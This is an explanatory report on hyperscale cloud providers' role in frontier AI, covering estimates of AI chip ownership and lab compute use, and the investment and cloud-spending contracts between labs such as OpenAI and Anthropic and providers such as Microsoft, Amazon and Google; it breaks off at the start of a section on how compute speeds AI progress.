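# Hyperscale cloud providers in frontier AI: their role, the risks of rapid expansion, and oversight

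## What is a hyperscale cloud provider, and how much of AI runs on its machines?

A hyperscale cloud provider, or hyperscaler, is a company that runs data centres at the largest scale. Five American companies are called hyperscalers: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and Meta. All except Meta, which builds mainly for its own use, rent out a large part of their computing capacity to other firms. Together they own most of the world's specialised AI hardware. Frontier labs, the organisations that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, depend heavily on that hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent it, while Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are part of companies that own it.

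The boom in AI hardware began after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. The next year, AI-related sales at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rose more than fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, publishes detailed open estimates of who holds how much hardware.

Defenders of the expansion point out that no lab could have built this much capacity alone. Critics worry that AI capabilities will advance faster than safety work, that a few cloud providers will gain power over the industry, that demand may never be high enough to cover the cost, and that people living near the data centres will pay part of it. Regulators have started to ask whether cloud providers should be held responsible for what runs on their machines.

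### Clouds, chips and gigawatts

Cloud computing means renting computers in someone else's data centre, a building that houses servers and the power lines, cooling and network cables they need. Customers use the computers over the internet and pay for time or capacity, while the cloud provider maintains the machines.

An AI data centre differs from other data centres in its chips. Neural networks need enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions, and an AI chip performs far more of them at once than an ordinary processor does. Examples in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* include Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. A single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all such chips, whoever designs them.

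A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second, and researchers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a coarse format that is precise enough for much AI work. Ten thousand H100s running at that speed for thirty days would perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, though real training runs reach only a fraction of peak speed.

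Epoch AI measures computing power, usually called "compute", in H100-equivalents rather than by counting chips, because a recent chip can perform as many operations as several older ones. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so in Epoch's example a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

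A known flaw of the unit is that it measures peak arithmetic and ignores memory and the links between chips, which can matter more when a finished model answers requests. Epoch AI regards its conversions as most accurate for training. Peak arithmetic and the capacity to run models can also grow at different rates. According to a November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times in a year, while capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6 times.

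Companies seldom publish chip counts, but they do announce the electrical power of their facilities. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts (MW), or a billion watts. On the figures Epoch AI uses, an H100 chip draws up to 700 watts by itself, 1,275 watts with its share of the server, and about 1,450 watts with networking and other computing equipment included. Cooling and electrical losses add to that. A gigawatt figure may therefore refer to "IT power", which covers only the computing equipment, or to the power drawn by the whole facility, and companies do not always specify which.

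In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. That hardware needs over 10 GW of power, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch has since put sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents.

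### From a reserved cluster to a product on sale

Anthropic, for example, runs its Claude models almost entirely on machines owned by other companies. Amazon set up Project Rainier to supply Anthropic with data centres full of Amazon's own Trainium chips. By the end of 2025, the project's Indiana campus held about 700,000 of these chips, equivalent to 470,000 Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch presumes that Anthropic uses all or nearly all of them.

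A lab reserves a cluster like this because training needs thousands of chips on one fast network for weeks or months. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. The chips process a vast body of text in batches, and after each batch the software measures the error in the model's predictions and adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced it. The chips have to exchange these adjustments constantly, so the lab can't rely on whatever machines happen to be free. Much of the time on such clusters goes to trial runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs.

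Training produces a set of files that hold the model's weights. The lab copies these files onto serving machines, which run the model to answer users' requests. This is called inference. It continues for as long as the model is in use, and it grows with the number of users. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025.

Anthropic sells access to Claude both directly and through cloud providers. Amazon offers outside labs' models on its Bedrock platform, Google does so on Vertex, and Microsoft does so within Azure. A bank that already keeps its data with Amazon can send requests to Claude through Bedrock, on Amazon's machines, and pay for them on its Amazon bill. Amazon may therefore own the data center, design the chips and run the platform that sells the model. Epoch roughly estimates that this channel brought in about $1 billion of Anthropic's $4.5 billion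 revenue in 2025 and used around 10% of its compute. Google can handle every step itself, since DeepMind trains its Gemini models on Google's TPUs and Google sells access to Gemini to businesses through Vertex.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held about a quarter of the world total and Meta roughly a tenth, which leaves over a third for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together. Chinese owners together held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

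The figure includes Meta, which has no cloud division and was not renting out its chips when Epoch made the count, although Epoch thinks it may begin to sell some capacity in 2026. The listed companies that do run clouds owned around 60% of the world's AI compute and kept a good part of it for their own products.

There is no public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI uses financial data to estimate how many each company has. It starts with Nvidia, which made most of them. Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue each quarter ($115.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025), and Epoch combines that revenue with chip prices to estimate how many chips of each type Nvidia sold. It then divides the chips among buyers. Nvidia has told investors several times that large cloud companies bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. To divide that half, Epoch takes estimates from Bloomberg's analysts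 and the research firm Omdia and adjusts them to fit Nvidia's statements. For 2025, it attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, about 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8% to Oracle. Epoch raised Meta's figure from 11% because Meta's capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly chips and data centres) had grown too fast to fit the lower one.

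Bulk discounts require a small correction. If hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and pay a fraction d less per chip than everyone else, each of their dollars buys (1 − hd)/(1 − d) times as many chips as the average price implies. With h at about one half and d between 5 and 10%, this factor is between 1.03 and 1.06.

Together, the five companies have about 60% of Nvidia compute. Their share of *all* AI compute is higher, mainly because Epoch credits every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon.

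By the same rule, Google is the world's largest owner of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's total at about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which almost 4 million are TPUs and about 1.2 million are Nvidia chips. If only Nvidia chips were counted, Google would trail Meta, which has 1.8 million, and Microsoft, which has more. According to Epoch, Google develops the TPU with the chip company Broadcom, and Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs develops Trainium with help from Marvell and Alchip. Lower cost is a large part of these chips' appeal. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Epoch, estimates that a TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than Nvidia's GB200, a chip of similar rated speed.

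The combined 71% is more reliable than the split between companies. Oracle's share for 2024 relies on a single firm's estimate, and Epoch treats Amazon's and Google's Nvidia purchases as nearly the same for lack of better evidence. Errors of this kind mostly shift chips from one hyperscaler to another without changing the total, which Nvidia's own statements establish fairly well.

Other weaknesses in the data could affect the estimated share. Epoch cannot break down the ownership of about a quarter of Nvidia's compute. It also estimates that smugglers moved between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025, and it assumes that none of those chips came out of the hyperscalers' orders. Epoch counts chips when the vendor books the sale, often to a server assembler, weeks or months before anyone switches them on. It leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own custom chips,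 which are still few in number. The estimate has also been revised at least once. When the dataset was new, an Epoch AI newsletter put the share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. Both versions show the share rising, and its level is probably accurate to within several percentage points.

At the end of November 2026, the published series still ended at the fourth quarter of 2025, and the scattered evidence for 2026 was mixed on whether the hyperscalers' share was still rising. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters to 2 million H100-equivalents, equal to two-fifths of Google's entire fleet at the end of 2025. But other companies can now own TPUs too. SemiAnalysis reported that Google would sell TPU systems to outside customers and that Anthropic wanted at least a million chips. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue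 accelerating in Q4* reports that Broadcom's chief executive confirmed that shipments for Anthropic are growing. Broadcom has also begun shipping OpenAI's first custom chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Nvidia told investors that customers outside the top five led its growth in the quarter to January 2026. The hyperscalers' share may well have stopped rising, but nobody has yet shown that it has.

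Neoclouds, young cloud providers that concentrate on AI, are the most important group among the smaller owners. CoreWeave is by far the largest, with about 850,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, some of them still waiting for power. The next largest are Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, and there are dozens of others. Neoclouds rent capacity to labs and to hyperscalers, including Microsoft, which rents it on to its own customers. Elon Musk's xAI built its own data centres, Colossus 1 and 2 in the Memphis area, which held about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. SpaceX has since absorbed xAI (the lab is now called SpaceXAI) and rents capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and even Google. By November 2026 Epoch ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in the world. Projects that Nvidia markets as "sovereign AI" brought in around 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025.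 Governments outside the United States promote these projects, but companies mostly own them.

### Who uses them

The best-known chatbots take up only part of this hardware. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the compute available to five leading labs at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines "use" as covering research, training and inference, on both rented and owned machines.

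| Lab | Compute used, December 2025 (median, H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main source of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rents from Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company |
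| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Own data centres |

OpenAI's figure has the firmest footing, because OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its total power capacity year by year: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The last of these would supply about 1.5 million average American homes. To turn it into chips, Epoch assumes that OpenAI's fleet mirrors what Nvidia was selling at the time. A Hopper chip such as the H100, with its share of servers and networking, takes 1,453 watts and counts as 1 H100-equivalent. A GB200, from the newer Blackwell generation, takes 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53. The estimated mix is 1.48 Hoppers for each Blackwell, so

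(1.48 × 1 + 2.53) ÷ (1.48 × 1,453 W + 2,090 W) ≈ 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

Multiplying by 1,900 MW gives about 1.8 million. Epoch's full model, which includes some older, less efficient A100 chips in the fleet and lets each assumption vary, gives a slightly lower median of 1.74 million.

The least certain part of the estimate is what OpenAI meant by "1.9 GW". Epoch gives a 90% chance that it meant IT power. If it meant the power of whole facilities, the estimate of its fleet falls to just over 1 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025 independently supports the higher estimate, since it implies about 1.64 million H100-equivalents at going rental prices.

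The other labs' figures are less certain. Anthropic's is based on a memo in which OpenAI, a rival with an interest in looking bigger, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less per unit for Trainium chips and TPUs, and widens the interval to account for this mismatch.

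Epoch's estimate for DeepMind requires even more assumptions. It starts with Google's 5 million H100-equivalents and assumes that 69% of them were running, which leaves 3.4 million. Google has disclosed that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, or 46% overall, which gives 1.58 million. The guesses could easily be off by a third in either direction. Even so, Google, which has more AI chips than any other company, may have given DeepMind fewer of them than OpenAI rents. Epoch calls its own split for Meta "vibe-sy"; it assigns about half of the compute to Meta's AI lab and half to the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

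Calculating shares from these numbers requires the total number of chips in operation, which nobody knows exactly. If chips take one quarter from sale to first use, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025; if they take two quarters, about 12 million were. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together used about 3.5 million, which is 22% of the larger total and 30% of the smaller. Epoch's own range, from its May article, is roughly 20 to 30%. All five labs together used 6.1 million, or between 38% and 51%. Their share was therefore probably less than half, though it would be slightly more than half if chips took two quarters to enter use.

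The count also depends on how one treats models that a cloud company runs for its own customers. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure on machines that OpenAI does not control, and Epoch leaves those machines out of OpenAI's total. Including them might raise the total by as much as a quarter.

Much of the world's other AI compute runs recommendation systems at Meta and Google. Smaller language-model developers, businesses that run openly downloadable models, and work on images, biology and robotics probably use much of it too.

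### How long the labs can outgrow the rest

OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025. Its compute grew faster because newer chips do more per watt, roughly quadrupling each year and rising 17-fold over the two years. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. A lab whose compute grows faster than the world's total must take a rising share of that total, and Epoch uses a simple example to show how soon such growth reaches a limit.

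Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute, close to Epoch's estimate for the end of 2025. Their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 each year, so after *t* years it stands at

20% × (4/3)^t.

That gives 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and 84% after five. The share doubles in about two and a half years. A few months into the sixth year, the formula gives a share above 100%, which is impossible. Well before then, either the two labs' growth must slow or the whole industry's must speed up.

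Epoch calls the illustration naïve, and its result depends heavily on its inputs. If the world's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate in Epoch's November item, and the labs still quadruple theirs, their share doubles in about 1.6 years and they reach the ceiling before the end of the fourth year. If the labs slow to the world's pace, their share stays the same. Recent spending suggests that they have not slowed yet. Epoch reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and a dollar buys more compute each year.

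A lab can expand by outbidding other users for chips that already exist or are on order. Once there are no more of these chips to obtain, it can expand only as fast as chip makers and data-centre builders increase supply. Long-term contracts tie up much of the remaining capacity, so less is available than the percentages suggest. A lab that wants this capacity before the contracts end has to persuade the current user to give it up, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from a competitor.

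## What do AI labs and cloud companies promise each other?

The contracts that reserve this capacity usually cover more than rental. In many of the largest, the cloud provider buys a stake in the lab, and the lab promises to spend a stated sum renting the provider's machines. The provider may also get a share of the lab's revenue, a licence to its models, or the right to be the only cloud provider that sells them.

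For years, outsiders knew these terms mainly from press releases and leaks. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over internal documents. A year later, its staff published the first systematic account of the terms, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. According to the FTC, the three partnerships together involved more than $20 billion of investment.

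### The standard bargain

The provider pays for shares in the lab, and the lab spends much of that money on the provider's cloud. FTC staff call this "circular spending". According to press reports at the time, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon, not counting anything it agreed to after Amazon's latest $4 billion investment. Google had invested $2.55 billion, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google.

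A stake bought this way can cost less than its price, because a provider charges more for compute than it spends to supply it. Say the provider invests a sum *I*, the lab spends a fraction *s* of it on the provider's cloud, and each dollar of cloud service costs the provider *c* dollars. The provider's net outlay is then

*I* × (1 − *s*(1 − *c*)).

If the lab spends 80% of a $1 billion investment on the provider's services, and each dollar of service costs 60 cents to supply, the stake costs the provider $680 million. The provider saves the other $320 million only if the machines would otherwise have stood idle. If another customer was waiting to pay full price for them, the provider loses that revenue and the stake costs it the full $1 billion.

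At least one provider has said publicly that separate teams negotiate its investments and its cloud contracts, but the internal documents cast doubt on this. One provider listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. Another passage describes the risk as small because the provider could resell the machines or use them itself if the lab ran out of money.

Several partnerships give the provider part of the lab's revenue, reportedly including revenue from customers who buy from the lab directly. Some restrict which cloud providers the lab can use or how it can release its models. OpenAI used Microsoft as its only cloud provider from 2019. In at least one partnership, the lab could not release a new model through its own service before it was available on the partner's cloud, or keep a substantially better version for its own customers.

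Providers also gained access to the labs' models, training methods and source code, in some cases with the right to sell what they received. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, and at least one could see the lab's customer numbers and weekly revenue. Engineers from one company sometimes worked inside the other. Providers can also use a lab's plans to decide which chips and data centres to build, and one described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for that purpose.

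Labs got discounts much larger than some that providers advertise, though FTC staff could not compare them with the discounts other large customers negotiate privately. Labs also got technical help and a say in the design of the provider's chips. One provider hoped this collaboration would prevent a major lab from training its models only on a competitor's chips.

FTC staff named three areas to watch. A cloud provider might favour its partner lab when compute or engineers are scarce, leaving too little for other developers. Minimum spending requirements and technical barriers might make it too costly for the lab to change clouds. The provider might also use what it learns about the lab to build competing products.

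Staff presented all of this as possibility. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, their confidential evidence only ran to September 2024, and they removed so many names that readers often can't tell which company a finding concerns. The law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) describes the study's significance under the Trump administration as uncertain. It also notes that two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from the study in part.

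### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. In 2020 it announced a supercomputer that it had built for OpenAI alone. By October 2024 it had reportedly invested $13.75 billion. Microsoft had such a broad licence to OpenAI's technology that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that the company could continue the work by itself if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data".

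In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and rewrote its agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft now held about 27% of the new company, a stake it valued at roughly $135 billion (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it claim OpenAI's new computing business before any other provider.

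Several of the remaining terms depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Until AGI arrived, Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft, and developers who wanted to build OpenAI's models into their own software through a cloud provider had to use Azure. An independent panel of experts would have to confirm any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. This check mattered because OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one.

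Amazon became a large partner of OpenAI in February 2026. It planned to invest $50 billion, and OpenAI planned to use 2 GW of Amazon's Trainium chips, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026). Amazon Web Services (AWS) also became the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. OpenAI had already struck a deal with Google's cloud the previous summer. Microsoft hinted that it might contest the Amazon deal but did not go to court.

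On 27 April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement again. OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud. Under the terms Microsoft published, Microsoft remains the "primary" cloud partner, and new OpenAI products appear on Azure first unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032, but other companies can now get one too. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft at the old percentage through 2030, up to a total cap, whatever progress its technology makes, so neither company's income now depends on when a panel recognises AGI. OpenAI (2026) presented the amendment as giving both companies more flexibility and certainty.

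Microsoft gave up its exclusivity, and OpenAI gave up the chance to end the revenue share early by reaching AGI. Microsoft also had reason to want a less exclusive relationship. Foley reports that OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of contracts signed but not yet delivered. That is about $281 billion from one customer that was not yet profitable.

### Anthropic and its suppliers

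Anthropic's contracts are easier to examine, because a company must file a prospectus before it can sell shares to the American public. Reporters saw a confidential draft in September 2026, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. Anthropic amended it on 2, 10 and 17 November.

Amazon has worked with Anthropic since 2023. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years, for up to 5 GW of new capacity. Amazon invested $5 billion immediately and promised up to $20 billion more, on top of an earlier $8 billion. The prospectus specifies that Anthropic will spend at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. Mint's *Explained* describes a "true-up" provision, under which Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less. If it had used $90 billion of services by the end of the term, it would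 owe another $20 billion. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach.

Press accounts differ on how much Amazon has paid Anthropic so far. Mint reports $13 billion, with an option to pay $20 billion more. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports about $18 billion, with up to $15 billion to come. Both add up to about $33 billion, so Amazon has most likely paid the first $5 billion of the optional $20 billion. The remaining $15 billion comes in three equal parts as Anthropic reaches agreed amounts of computing capacity.

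Despite its investment, Amazon has little formal control over Anthropic. Its economic stake is about 9%, and the agreement caps its ownership at 12%. It has neither a board seat nor a board observer. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a separate class of non-voting shares, Class N, held mainly by "strategic business partners", including Amazon and Google. These shares generally become ordinary voting shares if a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Anthropic's founders will control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote.

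Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google is larger than its commitment to Amazon, and it has risen with each version of the IPO filing. It was $111.1 billion through July 2033 in the September draft, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. It rose to $114.5 billion in the October filing and $121.3 billion in the amendment of 2 November, according to Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft, which runs from November 2026 to May 2033, rose from $31.4 billion in the draft to $44.9 billion in the public filing.

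Broadcom, which develops the TPU with Google, agreed in April 2026 to provide Anthropic with about 3.5 GW of TPU capacity between 2027 and 2031, according to InterCapital. Anthropic leases equipment under five-year contracts, with total rent of about $161.2 billion before interest. Unlike a cloud contract, which provides a service, a lease gives the lab the use of particular machines. In one such arrangement, described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, a company set up for the purpose borrowed about $35 billion, bought Google's chips with it and leases them to Anthropic. The debt appears on that company's books, and Broadcom guarantees up to $29 billion of it.

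Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX's AI business, which owns the Colossus data centres, is much looser. SpaceX disclosed in May 2026 that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or about $45 billion in total, and that either side could leave on 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison, 2026). By the October filing, the possible total had grown to $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the right to leave on 90 days' notice now applies only after initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

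The table leaves out smaller suppliers. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $44.6 billion to Nscale and about $41.3 billion to Lambda, both neoclouds. It also expects to buy more than $20 billion of capacity based on chips from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs. AMD has promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock.

| Partners and date | Money to the lab | The lab's commitment | Capacity | Exclusivity |
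|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI, 2019–2024 | $13.75 billion | "Billions", exact sum not public | Includes a supercomputer for OpenAI alone | Microsoft is the only cloud provider |
| Microsoft–OpenAI, October 2025 | No new investment announced; stake of about 27% | $250 billion more on Azure | Not stated | Developer access through Azure only, until AGI |
| Amazon–OpenAI, February 2026 | $50 billion planned | Use of Trainium; price not stated | 2 GW | AWS is the only outside cloud for Frontier |
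| Microsoft–OpenAI, April 2026 | No new investment announced | Revenue share through 2030, with a cap | Not stated | None, but products appear on Azure first |
| Microsoft–Anthropic, November 2025 | Part of a $26 billion share sale to partners, planned in 2026 | At least $44.9 billion to 2033 | Not stated | None |
| Amazon–Anthropic, April 2026 | $5 billion at once, up to $20 billion later | At least $110 billion to 2036 | Up to 5 GW | None; AWS is "primary" |
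| Google–Anthropic, from April 2026 | Option to buy up to $10 billion of stock | At least $121.3 billion to 2033 | Not stated | None |
| Broadcom–Anthropic, April 2026 | Part of the same $26 billion share sale | About $161.2 billion in rent | About 3.5 GW announced | None |
| SpaceX–Anthropic, May 2026 | None announced | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029 | Parts of Colossus 1 and 2 | None |

Anthropic plans the $26 billion share sale alongside its public offering, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom are among the buyers. Anthropic's suppliers are therefore still investing in it while it commits to pay them far larger sums.

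Calling these deals "circular" can be misleading, though. The newsletter TheZvi points out that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. On those figures, Anthropic had paid for most of its compute with revenue from customers and had spent little of its investors' money. That may change as larger bills come due.

Much of what customers pay also passes through the same cloud providers. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue, about $2.16 billion, came through Amazon's and Google's platforms, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). That is well above Epoch AI's rough estimate of $1 billion. Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar of these sales. In the first half of 2026, the share was 48% including Microsoft, and Anthropic paid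 all its sales partners $2.7 billion more in fees than a year earlier.

### What the published totals count

Newspapers have given at least five different totals for Anthropic's commitments. Adding up the contracts behind each figure resolves most of the differences.

Fortune's $475 billion, reported by Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, covers cloud purchases only. In billions of dollars, the October filing gives

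110 (Amazon) + 114.5 (Google) + 44.9 (Microsoft) + 120.5 (SpaceX) + 44.6 (Nscale) + 41.3 (Lambda) = 475.8.

Three of these amounts are minimums, while those for SpaceX and Nscale are maximums that Anthropic may never reach. Kahn also gives a total of up to $750 billion including chip leases. Adding Broadcom's leases brings the sum to only $637 billion. The rest is probably further TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, which Anthropic expects to cost $125 billion to $150 billion but has not bought at a fixed price. Tom's Hardware adds that full estimate and the AMD deal, for a total of $782 billion to $807 billion.

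Reuters' earlier figure of $518 billion comes from the September draft. It covers Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, SpaceX and AMD, but not Nscale or Lambda, and uses the lower amounts in that draft. Reuters reported that Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of it or would owe the money regardless of use. The first four companies account for $413.7 billion, which matches that share. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* rightly warns against treating this figure as interchangeable with the later $807 billion.

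Anthropic left its own total for purchase commitments and leases blank in October, then gave it as $895.4 billion a week later. Observer reports that the total was $900.9 billion by 10 November, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. For comparison, the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was just under $17 billion, or about $68 billion at an annual rate.

Unlike the press totals, the $895.4 billion excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion of payments under contracts without fixed prices, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. These probably include the later TPU capacity and the AMD deal. The fixed contracts described above, with Google's higher minimum, total about $644 billion. That leaves about $250 billion that Anthropic has promised to suppliers or landlords the press has not identified. Much of this might be for leases on data-centre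 buildings, since payments run until 2045 and the longest known cloud contract ends in 2036.

Anthropic may not have to pay all of this, because it can end some of the commitments and others depend on conditions not yet met. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) puts these at $213.8 billion in total, which leaves about $682 billion firm. Sean notes that even the firm commitments to the three big clouds turn into payments only as the providers deliver the capacity.

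### Bargaining power with several clouds

A second supplier gives a lab an alternative, and OpenAI's history suggests that this is very valuable. While Microsoft held its right of first refusal, a rival that made OpenAI an attractive offer risked losing the business to Microsoft. Four months after that right ended, Amazon was ready to invest $50 billion. Two months later, Microsoft agreed to an amendment that gave up the rest of its exclusivity. This sequence doesn't prove that Amazon's offer caused the amendment, but OpenAI had by then already begun to work around the exclusivity Microsoft was defending.

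The lab's advantage shrinks once it signs. If Anthropic expected to use only $100 billion of the $110 billion it has promised Amazon, moving $1 billion of that work to Google would save it nothing. It would pay Google $1 billion and still owe Amazon the full $110 billion. Until a lab reaches its minimum, extra compute from Amazon is in effect free while compute from other providers costs full price, so a threat to leave would not be credible. A lab that pauses training on safety grounds also still owes the minimum.

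A fast-growing lab keeps its bargaining power over capacity it has not yet ordered. If its power capacity triples in a year, as OpenAI's roughly did in both 2024 and 2025, it must add twice the capacity it started with, and providers can compete to supply all of it. But the lab can choose freely among their offers only if its software runs well on each provider's chips. Anthropic uses Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs, so it can make more suppliers compete for its orders than a lab whose software runs on only one kind of chip.

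But compute is scarce, so a lab that runs short can't hold out long for better terms from a cloud company. Anthropic told investors that future demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute". When Anthropic doesn't have enough, it buys capacity at short notice, which usually costs more per unit. A $5 billion charge for short-term compute was the main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third.

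Anthropic seems to have shifted more risk onto its smaller suppliers than onto Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which suggests it had a stronger position with the smaller ones. It owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses their machines. Nscale, by contrast, can bill only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Either side can cancel $34.9 billion of Lambda's contract if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its site in time. SpaceX's contract made it easy for either side to end the deal, and SpaceX could take back a large block of capacity on 90 days' notice.

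Cloud providers also work with more than one AI lab. Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, Microsoft sells both companies' models, and Google rents capacity to both while building its own models. David Berry, an analyst whom Foley quotes, thinks that both sides reduce their risk of lock-in, but that Microsoft can now choose the best models while OpenAI has to be among the best to attract cloud providers. His colleague Wes Miller sees the April amendment partly as a way to calm regulators who worried about lock-in.

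Using several clouds has clearly weakened any one provider's claim on a lab, but it has done less to free labs from the large providers as a group. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined total of at least $276.2 billion, and nearly half its revenue comes through their platforms. All three sell competing AI models and, as Anthropic warns investors, can see its prices and commercial terms. If Anthropic had a dispute with one of them over compute, it could also lose customers.

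## How much does the build-out speed up AI progress?

Labs commit to such sums because they expect more compute to give them better models, and so far it usually has. But compute improves models in several ways, and outsiders can measure some of these far better than others.

### From more chips to better models

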